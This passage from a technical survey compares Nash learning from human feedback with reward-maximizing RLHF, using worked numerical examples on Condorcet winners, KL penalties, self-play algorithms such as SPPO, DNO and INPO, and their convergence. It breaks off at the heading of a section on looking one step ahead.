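If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the population exactly and there is no penalty, the response with the highest score beats every other response by majority, so both policies always give it. Liu and colleagues prove this in the limit as the penalties shrink to zero.

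The two policies also agree under a weaker condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which Chawla and colleagues tested on language models. Under this condition, if a majority prefers A to B, then A does at least as well as B against every other response. A Condorcet winner therefore has the highest average win rate against any mix of responses, and so the highest fitted score.

When that condition fails, the policies can differ even though a Condorcet winner exists. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives an example in which five people rank three colors:

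| People | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Blue | Red | Green |
| 2 | Red | Green | Blue |

Three of the five people rank blue first, and blue beats each of the other colors by three to two, so the Nash policy always gives blue. But red has the highest Borda score because it wins seven individual comparisons (five against green and two against blue), while blue wins six and green wins two. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes RLHF without a penalty as always picking the option with the highest Borda score, so the reward-maximizing policy always gives red. These are the rankings from the earlier five-person example, with colors in place of letters. They violate strong stochastic transitivity because 60% prefer blue to red and everyone prefers red to green, yet only 60% prefer blue to green.

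The disagreement comes from how the scores are fitted. The majorities contain no cycle, so scores of 3 for blue, 2 for red and 1 for green would represent them and pick blue. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make the fitted ranking follow the majorities.

The same paper cites a 2025 result by Xiao and others that RLHF always selects a Condorcet winner if a single person labels each comparison. Real datasets usually have one judgment per pair, but the recorded preference is then always 0% or 100%, so the guarantee concerns the winner according to those labels. Suppose that one of the five people, drawn at random and independently for each pair of colors, labels that pair, so the same person may label more than one. Under these labels, red is the Condorcet winner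 40% of the time and blue 36% of the time. The labels form a cycle the other 24% of the time.

### Without a Condorcet winner

If there is no Condorcet winner and no two responses tie in a pairwise comparison, the Nash policy must mix at least three responses. The reward-maximizing policy gives a single response, unless several share the top score, in which case any mixture of them maximizes reward.

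A direct comparison between the two policies can easily fail to show how they differ. In the earlier example with ten people, the reward-maximizing policy always gives y₁, which ties with the lottery. The difference appears only against other opponents, such as y₃. An experiment that reports only the win rate of Nash learning against RLHF therefore does not measure the equilibrium's main theoretical advantage.

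### An experiment with three colors

*Jackpot!* tested these cases on Gemma 2 2B, in the favorite-color experiment whose cyclic case came up earlier. For each simulated population, the researchers generated 2,048 comparisons, each with two colors and one voter drawn at random. They fitted a reward model to these comparisons and trained one copy of Gemma to maximize the reward model's score with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained another copy with self-play preference optimization (SPO), which rewards each sampled response according to its win rate against the other samples. Neither training run used a KL penalty.

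| Simulated population | Trained with PPO | Trained with SPO |
|---|---|---|
| The five people above | Red | Blue |
| The same people, without green | Blue | Blue |
| Three groups in a cycle | Green | Each color about a third of the time |

Each policy gave the color shown almost every time, except where SPO produced a mixture. Dropping green reversed the PPO policy's choice, as expected from the fitted scores. In the cyclic case, the three colors have nearly equal scores, and PPO settles on one of them by chance.

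The results match the theory, but the task is too small to show much else. Three win rates determine the right answer, and SPO took those rates directly from the dataset. For ordinary text, SPO would need a preference model that generalizes to responses nobody has compared.

The training settings also favored a mixture in the cyclic case. SPO trained for 30 epochs and PPO for four, and the researchers increased SPO's entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs. The bonus and the even sample of colors they added to each batch both push the model toward an even mixture, which happens to be the equilibrium. A cycle with unequal majorities would have been a better test. With the ten people's preferences, for example, the model would have had to learn probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%.

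### With a KL penalty

A penalty makes the two policies differ even when the Bradley–Terry formula is exact. If the reference policy gives two responses y and y′ equally often, and a share P of people prefer y to y′, then by the earlier formula for two responses, the log-odds of y under the Nash policy are (P − ½) / τ.

For the reward-maximizing policy, the log-odds are the difference in scores divided by β. Under Bradley–Terry, that difference is the logit of P, defined as log(P / (1 − P)), so

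log(π(y) / π(y′)) = logit(P) / β.

With P = 0.6 and τ = β = 0.1, the Nash policy gives y 73% of the time and the reward-maximizing policy 98%.

Equal coefficients are not a fair comparison, however. The Nash payoff is a probability, while the score is measured in log-odds. Near an even split, logit(P) is about 4(P − ½), so the same preference counts about four times as much when expressed as a score. Setting β = 4τ removes most of the difference:

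| Share preferring y | Nash, τ = 0.1 | Reward, β = 0.1 | Reward, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52.5% | 59.9% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 73.1% | 98.3% | 73.4% |
| 75% | 92.4% | over 99.99% | 94.0% |
| 99% | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Another approach is to require both policies to stay within the same fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, as *Distortion of AI Alignment* does (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025). With two responses, the policies then coincide, because each raises the probability of the preferred response as far as the limit allows.

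With three or more responses, the policies can still differ, though often only slightly. Suppose the Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃, and the reference policy gives all three equally often. With τ = 0.1, the Nash policy gives them 1.7%, 94.4% and 4.0% of the time. With β = 0.5, the reward-maximizing policy gives them 1.2%, 94.2% and 4.7% of the time. Both have a KL divergence of about 0.85 from the reference policy.

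The two policies differ more when people strongly prefer a response that the reference policy rarely gives. Even if everyone prefers y, the Nash policy multiplies its odds under the reference policy by at most exp(1 / (2τ)), which is 148 at τ = 0.1. The reward-maximizing policy has no such limit, because scores can be arbitrarily large. If 99% of people prefer y to y′, but the reference policy gives y′ a thousand times as often, the Nash policy with τ = 0.1 gives y only 12% of the time, while the reward-maximizing policy with β = 0.4 gives it 99% of the time.

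The ceiling is useful when data are scarce. If only three people compared a pair and all three chose y, the observed log-odds are infinite, but the observed win rate is 1, only 0.5 above one half. Shi and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Azar and others with the argument that log-odds methods tend to overfit for this reason. But the ceiling also limits the effect of a real consensus, which could matter if the reference policy often gives a dangerous answer that nearly everyone rejects.

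### When the model cannot use every policy

Munos and colleagues show that a restriction on the available policies can also separate the two optima under exact Bradley–Terry preferences. They use the same three scores as above. With no restriction, both methods would always give y₂. Now suppose that the policy must give y₁ exactly twice as often as y₂. The two extreme options are to always give y₃, or to never give it and split between y₁ and y₂ in the ratio of two to one:

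| Policy | Average score | Wins against the other |
|---|---|---|
| Always y₃ | 0.69 | 50.5% |
| Two thirds y₁, one third y₂ | 0.73 | 49.5% |

Reward maximization selects the mixture, while Nash learning selects y₃. The high score of y₂ raises the mixture's average reward, but y₂ appears in only a third of the comparisons, so it can win at most a third of them. A real model could face a similar restriction if training on one response also changed the probability of another. Munos and colleagues note that a strong KL penalty on the split between y₁ and y₂ would have much the same effect.

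The margin in this example is tiny, but it can be much larger with other scores. If the scores were 0, 20 and 5, reward maximization would still choose the mixture, even though people would prefer y₃ to it 66% of the time. The choice would depend on the gap between 5 and 20, which would be very hard to estimate from the data. A response that leads y₁ by 5 is already preferred by 99.3% of people, and one that leads by 20 is preferred by practically everyone.

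### Which policy satisfies people more on average?

A policy that wins more comparisons doesn't necessarily make people better off on average, because comparisons don't record how much people care. In the color example, suppose each person's favorite is worth 1 to them, the middle color 0.5 and the worst 0. Red is then worth 0.7 on average and blue 0.6, so the reward-maximizing policy is better. But if the three who rank blue first value red at only 0.1, everyone's rankings stay the same, yet red's average falls to 0.46 and blue is better.

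Gölz and colleagues model a population in which each person assigns each response y a utility u(y) between 0 and 1, and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(k(u(y) − u(y′))), where k measures how reliably people choose what they value more. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 may achieve only half the highest possible average utility.

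Without a KL limit, the Nash policy has a distortion of

(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

At k = 5, a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time. The Nash policy's worst-case distortion is then 2.53, so it always achieves at least 39% of the best possible average. No method can improve on this worst case if each person provides only one comparison. For large k, reward maximization has a distortion of at least about k, roughly twice that of the Nash policy.

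The gap widens when both policies must stay within the same KL divergence of the reference policy. The Nash policy's distortion remains about k / 2 for large k, while the reward-maximizing policy's distortion can grow exponentially with k. The latter can be unbounded at a fixed k if the two responses in each comparison are not sampled independently. This is probably because only the highest score matters without the KL limit, whereas a constrained policy also depends on the spacing of the other scores, which a badly fitting reward model can get wrong.

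These results strongly support using the Nash policy to protect against bad cases. They do not imply that it gives higher average utility than the reward-maximizing policy in a typical population, and in the color example with evenly spaced utilities it gives less.

### Changing the payoff

Shi and colleagues put both methods in one framework by letting the payoff be any function Ψ of the population preference. The policy π then solves

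max over π of min over π′ of E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))],

where y comes from π and y′ from π′. Ordinary Nash learning uses Ψ(P) = P. If Ψ(P) is the logit of P and the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the payoff is r(y) − r(y′). The opponent's response then has no effect on which response is best for the first player, who simply maximizes the average score. This remains true if each player also pays a KL penalty, so the equilibrium is exactly the reward-maximizing policy with β = τ. The difference between the two methods under Bradley–Terry therefore comes entirely from the payoff.

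When preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, solving the log-odds game is no longer equivalent to maximizing a fitted score. In the color example, its solution is blue, because the game is based on pairwise comparisons and blue wins both of its pairs.

Shi and colleagues ask which payoffs guarantee that the policy always gives a Condorcet winner when there is one. Assuming no ties between different responses, the exact condition is

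Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½.

The payoff does not have to increase with the size of the majority. The condition is sufficient because a player who always gives the Condorcet winner gets at least Ψ(½) against any opponent, and every other policy gets less than Ψ(½) against that player.

For payoffs that are continuous at ½ and satisfy this condition, the policy is certain to mix responses in the absence of a Condorcet winner if and only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) for every t. It is certain to stay within the Smith set if and only if the two sides are always equal. Equality means that the game is symmetric apart from a constant. Applying the conditions to some possible payoffs gives:

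| Payoff | Always gives a Condorcet winner | Mixes if there is none | Stays in the Smith set |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logit of P | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P² | Yes | Yes | No |
| log P | Yes | No | No |

Using log P as the payoff, by analogy with the log-probabilities on which language models are usually trained, favors safe responses because it penalizes heavy losses more than it rewards big wins. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by a two-thirds majority, and all three beat D by 51 to 49. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, each of those three has an average payoff of −0.732, while D has a payoff of log 0.49 = −0.713. The first player therefore always chooses D, although a majority prefers each of the other responses to D.

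Squaring the win probability has the opposite effect and rewards risk. Suppose six responses form two cycles of three, with majorities of two thirds within each cycle, and every response in the upper cycle beats every response in the lower one by 51 to 49. The first player then gives responses from the lower cycle 23% of the time.

Even payoffs that meet every condition in the table can produce different mixtures. For the ten people in the earlier example, the payoff P gives probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%, while the log-odds payoff gives 18.5%, 18.5% and 63.1%. Both lotteries stay within the Smith set, so Shi and colleagues' conditions give no reason to prefer either one, but population consistency is a reason to prefer P.

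## How do self-play algorithms train a language model on pairwise preferences?

Nash-MD trains a model against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. Sampling from that blend is awkward, so later algorithms use plain self-play. In each round, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge compares them, and training makes the winners more likely. The algorithms differ mainly in their training loss.

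### One policy for both players

The standard way to solve a game by learning is to train two policies against each other. For language models, this means keeping two large networks in memory, and the training is often unstable. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that one policy can play both sides. Their method is self-play preference optimization (SPO), which *Jackpot!* used in its favorite-color experiment.

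The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose both players start with the same policy and use the same learning rule. Swapping the players swaps their payoffs, so each response is worth as much to one player as to the other. Both players therefore make the same update, and their policies stay identical in every round, so the algorithm needs to train only one policy. If the learning rule does about as well in the long run as the best fixed policy would have done, the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the von Neumann winner.

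In each round, the reward for a response is its win rate against the current policy, P(y ≻ πₜ). *REBEL* (2024) explains that, for a language model, the developer samples at least two responses to each prompt, has a judge compare every pair, and uses each response's share of wins as its reward. Unlike the score from a fixed reward model, this reward changes with the policy. In rock-paper-scissors, paper gets a high reward while the policy mostly plays rock, but once the policy mostly plays paper, scissors gets a higher reward than paper.

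Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small games and simulated robots, not on language models. When three groups' preferences over three options formed a cycle, SPO came very close to the equilibrium for a range of group sizes, whereas training on a learned reward typically settled on a single option. In another test, a four-legged robot moved around a plane. A run lost to any run that ended up to 45 degrees ahead of it around the center. During training, the robot's end point swept out full circles. The robot covered every direction evenly, as the equilibrium requires, but only on average over many versions of the policy.

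### The shared update

For language models, SPO's learning rule becomes

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ πₜ) / η) / Zₜ,

where Zₜ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the policy that maximizes P(π ≻ πₜ) − η KL(π ‖ πₜ), so each round is an RLHF problem with the win rate as the score and the current policy as the reference. A larger η means a smaller step. (In the Nash-MD formulas, η multiplied the win rate, so it had the opposite effect.)

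Take the cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe, where each majority is two thirds, and suppose the current policy favors A. With η = 0.1, one update gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Win rate against it | 50.0% | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| New policy | 47.9% | 15.8% | 36.3% |

C gains probability because it beats A, the most common response. People prefer the new policy's response to the old one's 50.9% of the time. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy produced by the exact update wins at least ½ + η KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ) of its comparisons with its predecessor, because leaving the policy unchanged would achieve ½ in the maximization. In the example, this bound is 50.4%. But a policy can keep beating its predecessor without approaching the equilibrium, as the circling robot shows.

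As in RLHF, the constant Zₜ is impossible to compute for a real language model, so the methods below train a network to approximate the update from sampled responses.

### Fitting each response's win rate

Taking logarithms turns the update into a target for each response:

log(πₜ₊₁(y) / πₜ(y)) = P(y ≻ πₜ) / η − log Zₜ.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, fit this target by squared regression. Their method, SPPO, replaces log Zₜ with 1/(2η) and minimizes the average of

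[log(π(y) / πₜ(y)) − (P̂(y ≻ πₜ) − ½) / η]²,

where P̂ is the estimated win rate. A response that wins more than half of its comparisons should become more likely, and one that wins exactly half should stay as it is.

The constant is sensible because a policy's average win rate against itself is one half, but it is slightly too small unless every response has the same win rate. In the example, the targets are 0 for A, −0.417 for B and 0.417 for C, which would make the new probabilities add up to 104.4%. The closest possible fit gives A 48.1%, B 16.1% and C 35.8%. The exact update would give B 15.8%, so the error is minor for a step of this size.

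Wu and colleagues chose to fit each response separately because pairwise losses, such as DPO's, control only the gap between two responses. Such a loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. SPPO gives the preferred response its own target, which should make that response more likely.

### Fitting the difference between two responses

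Pairwise losses have the advantage that Zₜ cancels exactly. Subtracting the target for y′ from the target for y leaves only the difference between their win rates, divided by η. *REBEL* fits this difference by squared regression. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), the method of Rosset and colleagues, uses cross-entropy, the loss that reward models use. It defines

z = σ(P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y′ ≻ πₜ)),

ẑ = σ(η log(π(y) / πₜ(y)) − η log(π(y′) / πₜ(y′))),

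and minimizes the average of −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ). The loss is lowest when ẑ = z for every pair, which gives the exact update. For C against B in the example, the win rates differ by 0.083, so z = 0.521. To match it, the policy must make C 2.3 times as likely as B, up from equally likely.

SPPO and DNO both need an estimate of each response's win rate, which requires many comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid this step. Their method, INPO, solves the game with a KL penalty of strength τ, so its update also pulls the policy toward the reference policy μ:

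πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1 − τ/η) · μ(y)^(τ/η) · exp(P(y ≻ πₜ) / η).

This differs from the Nash-MD update only in that the win rates are against the current policy itself, which is easy to sample from. INPO draws two responses independently from πₜ, asks a judge which is better, and minimizes the average of

[hₜ(π, y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2η)]²,

where y⁺ is the winner, y⁻ is the loser, and

hₜ(π, y, y′) = log(π(y) / π(y′)) − (τ/η) log(μ(y) / μ(y′)) − (1 − τ/η) log(πₜ(y) / πₜ(y′)).

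The same constant, 1/(2η), works for every pair because training averages over many judgments. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of hₜ, so the target for hₜ(π, y, y′) is 1/(2η) if y wins and −1/(2η) if y′ wins. The average target is then (P(y ≻ y′) − ½) / η. But hₜ is a difference between a number for y and a number for y′, so it cannot match these averages when they form a cycle. The best fit gives each response its average target over opponents drawn from πₜ, which is (P(y ≻ πₜ) − ½) / η. The update requires the difference between two such numbers.

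In the example, two thirds of people prefer B to C. If we ignore the penalty and again set η = 0.1, direct comparisons between B and C have an average target of −1.67 for C over B. Yet the best fit for C over B is +0.83, because half of each response's opponents are A, which beats B and loses to C. INPO therefore correctly raises C's probability relative to B's using single comparisons, without estimating a win rate.

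Online IPO uses the same kind of squared loss. It builds on identity preference optimization (IPO), an earlier method that drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. Setting η = τ in INPO removes the current policy from hₜ and leaves the IPO loss,

[log(π(y⁺) / π(y⁻)) − log(μ(y⁺) / μ(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ)]².

The result of training with this loss depends on where the responses come from. If they come from a fixed policy, training finds the best reply to that policy. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) points out that some other policy may still beat the result. Online IPO keeps drawing new pairs from the policy as it trains. If training converges, the policy is the best reply to itself, which makes it the regularized Nash policy. Wu and colleagues credit this observation to a 2024 paper by Daniele Calandriello and others.

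Online IPO has to refresh its samples often. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and τ = 0.01. The best reply to the current policy in the example then gives C 98% of the time. The best reply to that gives B almost every time, the next gives A, and so on around the cycle. INPO avoids such jumps by setting η larger than τ, which keeps each new policy close to the last.

### Where practice departs from the theory

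The win rates that SPPO and DNO use are rough estimates. Wu and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and used PairRM, a small pairwise preference model, to compare them. In the example, comparing C with four random opponents gives a standard error of about seven percentage points, even if the judge's estimate of every population preference is exact. That is larger than C's true margin over one half, which is four points. Errors on different prompts may partly cancel, and Wu and colleagues report that using two responses instead of five for the estimates made little difference after three rounds.

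They also trained only on the best and worst of the five responses, although the theory assumes random samples. INPO's averaging argument would fail with this selection, because it holds only if each response is compared with typical opponents.

SPPO's experiments also depart from the theory in their step size. The convergence proof calls for small steps, but the experiments multiplied the win rate by 1,000, which corresponds to η = 0.001. At that setting, the training target for a response with an estimated win rate of 60% is to become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Each round made only one pass over about 20,000 prompts with a low learning rate, so training presumably stopped long before reaching such targets. The loss would then mainly push each response's probability up or down in proportion to its win rate minus one half, much like the gradient step in Nash-MD-PG.

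The practical version of DNO samples several responses, adds one from GPT-4, and ranks them all. It keeps only pairs with a large gap in quality and trains on them with the DPO loss, using the current policy as the reference. This amounts to setting z = 1 for every pair. The true z cannot exceed 0.73, since two win rates differ by at most 1. A target of 1 also has no finite solution, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the responses widens. Rosset and colleagues argue that filtering for large gaps and rescaling η make the approximation reasonable.

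The DPO loss can still move the policy in the right direction, because a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores. If developers draw random pairs from the current policy, those scores are the win rates that self-play uses as rewards. Swamy and colleagues likewise suggest that ordinary RLHF or DPO may find the equilibrium on average if developers collect new comparisons from the current policy often enough. Filtering the pairs and adding a teacher's responses weaken this argument.

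Wu and colleagues note that GPT-4 gave each response a numerical score in DNO's experiments. This is a more basic problem because scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Training on them may improve a model, but it can't test whether the method handles intransitive preferences.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They list further ways it departs from the theory, such as mixing in pairs from earlier rounds, and conclude that the theory's guarantees do not apply to it.

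Finally, the basic guarantee for SPO, SPPO and DNO applies to the average policy, but developers release one checkpoint. A developer could use the average policy by picking a saved model at random for each response. Swamy and colleagues and Rosset and colleagues instead keep the checkpoint that does best on validation data. If training circles the equilibrium, as it did for the robot, that checkpoint may strongly favor one response even though the average policy is well mixed. INPO's theory covers the last policy, but only for exact updates of the penalized game.

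### Confident judgments about near-identical responses

Self-play also depends on how well the judge's probabilities reflect uncertainty. Two responses from the same model are often nearly the same, and people would split about evenly between them. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often gives one of them a probability of winning close to 1, even when their semantic similarity score exceeds 0.9. SPPO treats these probabilities as exact targets, so it makes one response much more likely and the other much less likely, even though they hardly differ. Chen and colleagues argue that fitting this noise destabilizes training.

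Their method, S-SPPO, moves each estimated win rate toward one half when the responses are similar:

P̂_c = ½ + (1 − S)(P̂ − ½).

Here S is a similarity between 0 and 1, which a separate embedding model computes from the two texts. If the estimated win rate is 95%, the target is 54.5% when S = 0.9 and 86% when S = 0.2. S-SPPO also adds a penalty when the trained network's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses are too similar. Chen and colleagues included this penalty because targets near one half might otherwise leave the model unable to tell responses apart.

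Llama-3-8B trained with S-SPPO reached a win rate of 52.19% on AlpacaEval 2.0, or 47.46% when adjusted for length. AlpacaEval's judge is a language model too, so these scores do not measure how well the corrected targets match human opinion.

Chen and colleagues prove that their correction keeps the game constant-sum, since P̂_c(y ≻ y′) and P̂_c(y′ ≻ y) still sum to one. But it can change the equilibrium. Suppose the three majorities in the cycle are equal, and the similarity is 0.5 between A and B and zero for the other pairs. The correction halves A's margin over B, so by the formula for a cycle of three, the lottery changes from an even mixture to 40% A, 40% B and 20% C. This change distorts the result if the judge's original margins were right. The correction could also hide a justified preference, since two pieces of medical advice that differ only by a "not" may have high measured similarity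 but opposite meanings.

### Conversations, more opponents and images

The algorithms so far compare single responses, but the value of a message can depend on what follows. A clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer until the user replies. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, therefore have the judge compare two complete conversations. Their method, MTPO, plays the preference game over whole conversations, with a KL penalty at every turn.

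The model still has to learn which messages helped. Let x be the conversation so far and y the model's next message. MTPO estimates

Q(x, y) = E[P(finished conversation ≻ π′) − α · (KL penalties from this turn on)],

where α sets the strength of the penalty and π′ is the opponent. The expectation is over ways the conversation could continue under the current policy. The opponent's conversation starts from the original prompt, not from x, because a good policy must also beat conversations that would never have reached x. Lang and colleagues prove that improving the policy turn by turn according to these values improves its overall payoff. MTPO does so with mirror descent and self-play.

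Other work adds more opponents. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that training against a single opponent can make a policy oscillate and give it a narrow view of people's preferences. In their method, MNPO, each of n players updates its policy according to

πᵢ,ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [∏ πⱼ,ₜ(y)]^(1/(n − 1)) · exp(average of P(y ≻ πⱼ,ₜ) / η),

where the product and the average run over the other players. If all players have the same policy, this is exactly the SPO update, so extra players make a difference only when their policies differ. MNPO achieves this by using earlier versions of the model as opponents.

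MNPO trains with INPO's squared loss with the constant 1/(2η) and draws both responses from the current policy. By the averaging argument above, those comparisons measure win rates against the current policy, not against its earlier versions. The loss therefore matches the MNPO update only if the differences between responses' win rates are the same against the current policy as against the earlier versions. A variant uses different judges for different opponents, but it has no convergence guarantee.

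Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, apply INPO's update to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps. The probability of a finished image is intractable to compute, so their method, Diff.-NPO, uses the probabilities of individual denoising steps. Like INPO, it compares the new model with both the reference model and the previous version, but it replaces the squared loss with −log σ(βhₜ), where β is a scaling constant. This is a Bradley–Terry loss, so with random pairs from the current model it should recover the order of the win rates but not their exact differences.

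### Finding the equilibrium without training

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and solve the game each time a user sends a prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) proposes two ways of doing this. Both need samples from the model but not access to its parameters, so they work with models available only through an API.

Best-of-Nash draws N responses from the model, has a preference model compare every pair, and uses linear programming to find the maximal lottery over the N candidates. It then samples the answer from that lottery. Best-of-N instead returns the candidate with the highest reward.

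Nash Mirror Descent replaces the linear program with repeated updates like SPO's, starting from an even mixture of the candidates. Each round applies the latest win rates twice, the second time as a forecast of the next round's win rates. The method returns the average of the policies from all rounds, which is easy to store because each policy is a list of N probabilities. The updates are faster than the linear program for large N, but they still require the pairwise comparisons.

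Hosseini and colleagues prove that with enough candidates, the duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3εC. ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs drawn from the original model. C measures how poorly the original model covers the possible responses, and they define it as one divided by the probability of the rarest possible response. The duality gap can never exceed 1, so if ε is 0.05, the bound is informative only when every possible response has a probability above 15%. That can hold for a short list of fixed answers but not for ordinary text. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases in which no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor, so a tighter guarantee would need further assumptions about the model or the preferences.

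## Do the algorithms converge to the equilibrium?

Self-play generally finds the Condorcet winner when there is one. But when the best responses form a cycle, plain self-play can circle the equilibrium or drift away from it, even if every update is exact. Newer algorithms have been proved to converge, but only under assumptions that language models do not meet.

### Why self-play can circle

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is an even mixture. Suppose a policy starts with 50% rock and follows the SPO update, which multiplies each action's probability by exp(win rate / η) and rescales. Counting a draw as half a win, paper wins 62.5% against the starting policy, rock 50% and scissors 37.5%. With η = 0.5, the policy changes as follows:

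| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 62.5% |
| After 3 updates | 31.8% | 53.0% | 15.2% | 60.6% |
| After 6 updates | 9.1% | 51.0% | 40.0% | 71.0% |
| After 9 updates | 14.2% | 10.3% | 75.5% | 82.6% |
| Average of all ten policies | 24.8% | 38.9% | 36.3% | 57.1% |

Each update responds to the previous policy, so the correction always comes too late. The probability of paper keeps growing after scissors has become the better action, and the probability of scissors then overshoots in the same way.

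The drift follows from the update formula. Taking logarithms and averaging over the equilibrium π\* gives

KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) = KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) + log Zₜ − P(π\* ≻ πₜ) / η.

If π\* uses every action, it ties with every policy, so the last term is 1/(2η). Zₜ is the average of exp(win rate / η) over actions drawn from πₜ, and the average win rate of these actions is one half. Because the exponential is convex, log Zₜ is at least 1/(2η), so the distance to the equilibrium never shrinks. In the example, it grows from 0.06 to 0.40 in nine updates. Smaller steps slow this growth but do not reverse it.

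With infinitely small steps, the distance to the equilibrium stays constant. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that for a broad family of learning rules, the path from almost every starting point then returns arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. The exception is a game whose only equilibrium is a single action. In a preference game that action is a Condorcet winner, so circling is a problem only for prompts that lack one.

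### Why the average still converges

The average policy in the table is much harder to beat than the last one. A fixed response's average win rate over T rounds equals its win rate against the average policy π̄:

(1/T) Σ P(y ≻ πₜ) = P(y ≻ π̄).

The learner wins exactly half the time against itself in every round. If no fixed response would have improved on that by more than R per round on average, then no response beats the average policy π̄ more than ½ + R of the time. With a well-chosen step size, the standard bound for n responses over T rounds is R ≤ √(log n / 2T). For three responses, this bound falls below one percentage point after about 5,500 rounds.

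To use the average, a developer would have to keep all those policies. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so 5,500 copies would fill 88 terabytes. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call this prohibitive. Saving only small adapters would take less space, but the server would still have to switch among thousands of them. This is why researchers are interested in last-iterate convergence.

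### A penalty stops the circling but moves the target

A KL penalty pulls every update toward the reference policy μ, which damps the rotation. Nash-MD's distance to the regularized Nash policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/T, as Munos and colleagues proved. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, show that exact updates of the kind INPO uses do better. If s = 1/η is the step size and τ the strength of the penalty, then

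KL(π\*_τ ‖ πₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − sτ/2)ᵏ · KL(π\*_τ ‖ μ),

provided that s is at most τ / (τ² + ½). Here π\*_τ is the regularized Nash policy, and training starts from μ. Convergence like this, where each update cuts the error by a constant factor, is called linear. At τ = 0.1, the largest allowed step halves the bound every 70 updates. At τ = 0.01, halving it takes about 6,900.

A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the policy further from the equilibrium of the original game. In the earlier cycle with two-thirds majorities and a reference policy that gives A 60% of the time, an opponent who always gives C beats the reference policy 56.7% of the time. It beats the regularized Nash policy 55.0% of the time at τ = 0.1 and 50.4% at τ = 0.01. The shift is acceptable if the developer wants to stay close to a trusted reference policy.

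### Moving the reference policy

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, remove the shift by moving the reference policy. Their method, MPO, solves the penalized game, makes the solution the new reference policy, and solves the game again. COMAL follows the same plan. Each stage produces a policy that satisfies

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ πₜ₊₁) / τ).

This is the SPO update with one change: the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. Repeating the earlier calculation now gives

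KL(π\* ‖ πₜ₊₁) = KL(π\* ‖ πₜ) − KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ) − [P(π\* ≻ πₜ₊₁) − ½] / τ.

The equilibrium never wins less than half the time, so neither subtracted term is negative, and the distance cannot grow whatever the value of τ. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities and τ = 0.1, the first two stages give:

| Policy | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference policy | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 56.7% |
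| After one stage | 47.5% | 17.4% | 35.2% | 55.0% |
| After two stages | 33.6% | 21.7% | 44.7% | 52.0% |

The distance to the even mixture falls from 0.145 to 0.082 and then 0.043, and later stages continue to cut it roughly in half.

In practice it is hard to tell when a stage has reached its equilibrium, so Wang and colleagues replace the reference policy after a fixed number of updates. COMAL's proof allows approximate solutions, but it assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. Neither theorem gives the number of stages needed.

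Liu and colleagues tested convergence on three responses in a cycle with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. Iterative versions of DPO and IPO, as well as SPPO, circled and moved away from the equilibrium. INPO settled at a point away from the equilibrium, as expected from its fixed penalty. Only COMAL reached the equilibrium, where the responses have probabilities of 36%, 27% and 36% by the formula for a cycle of three.

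### Looking one step ahead

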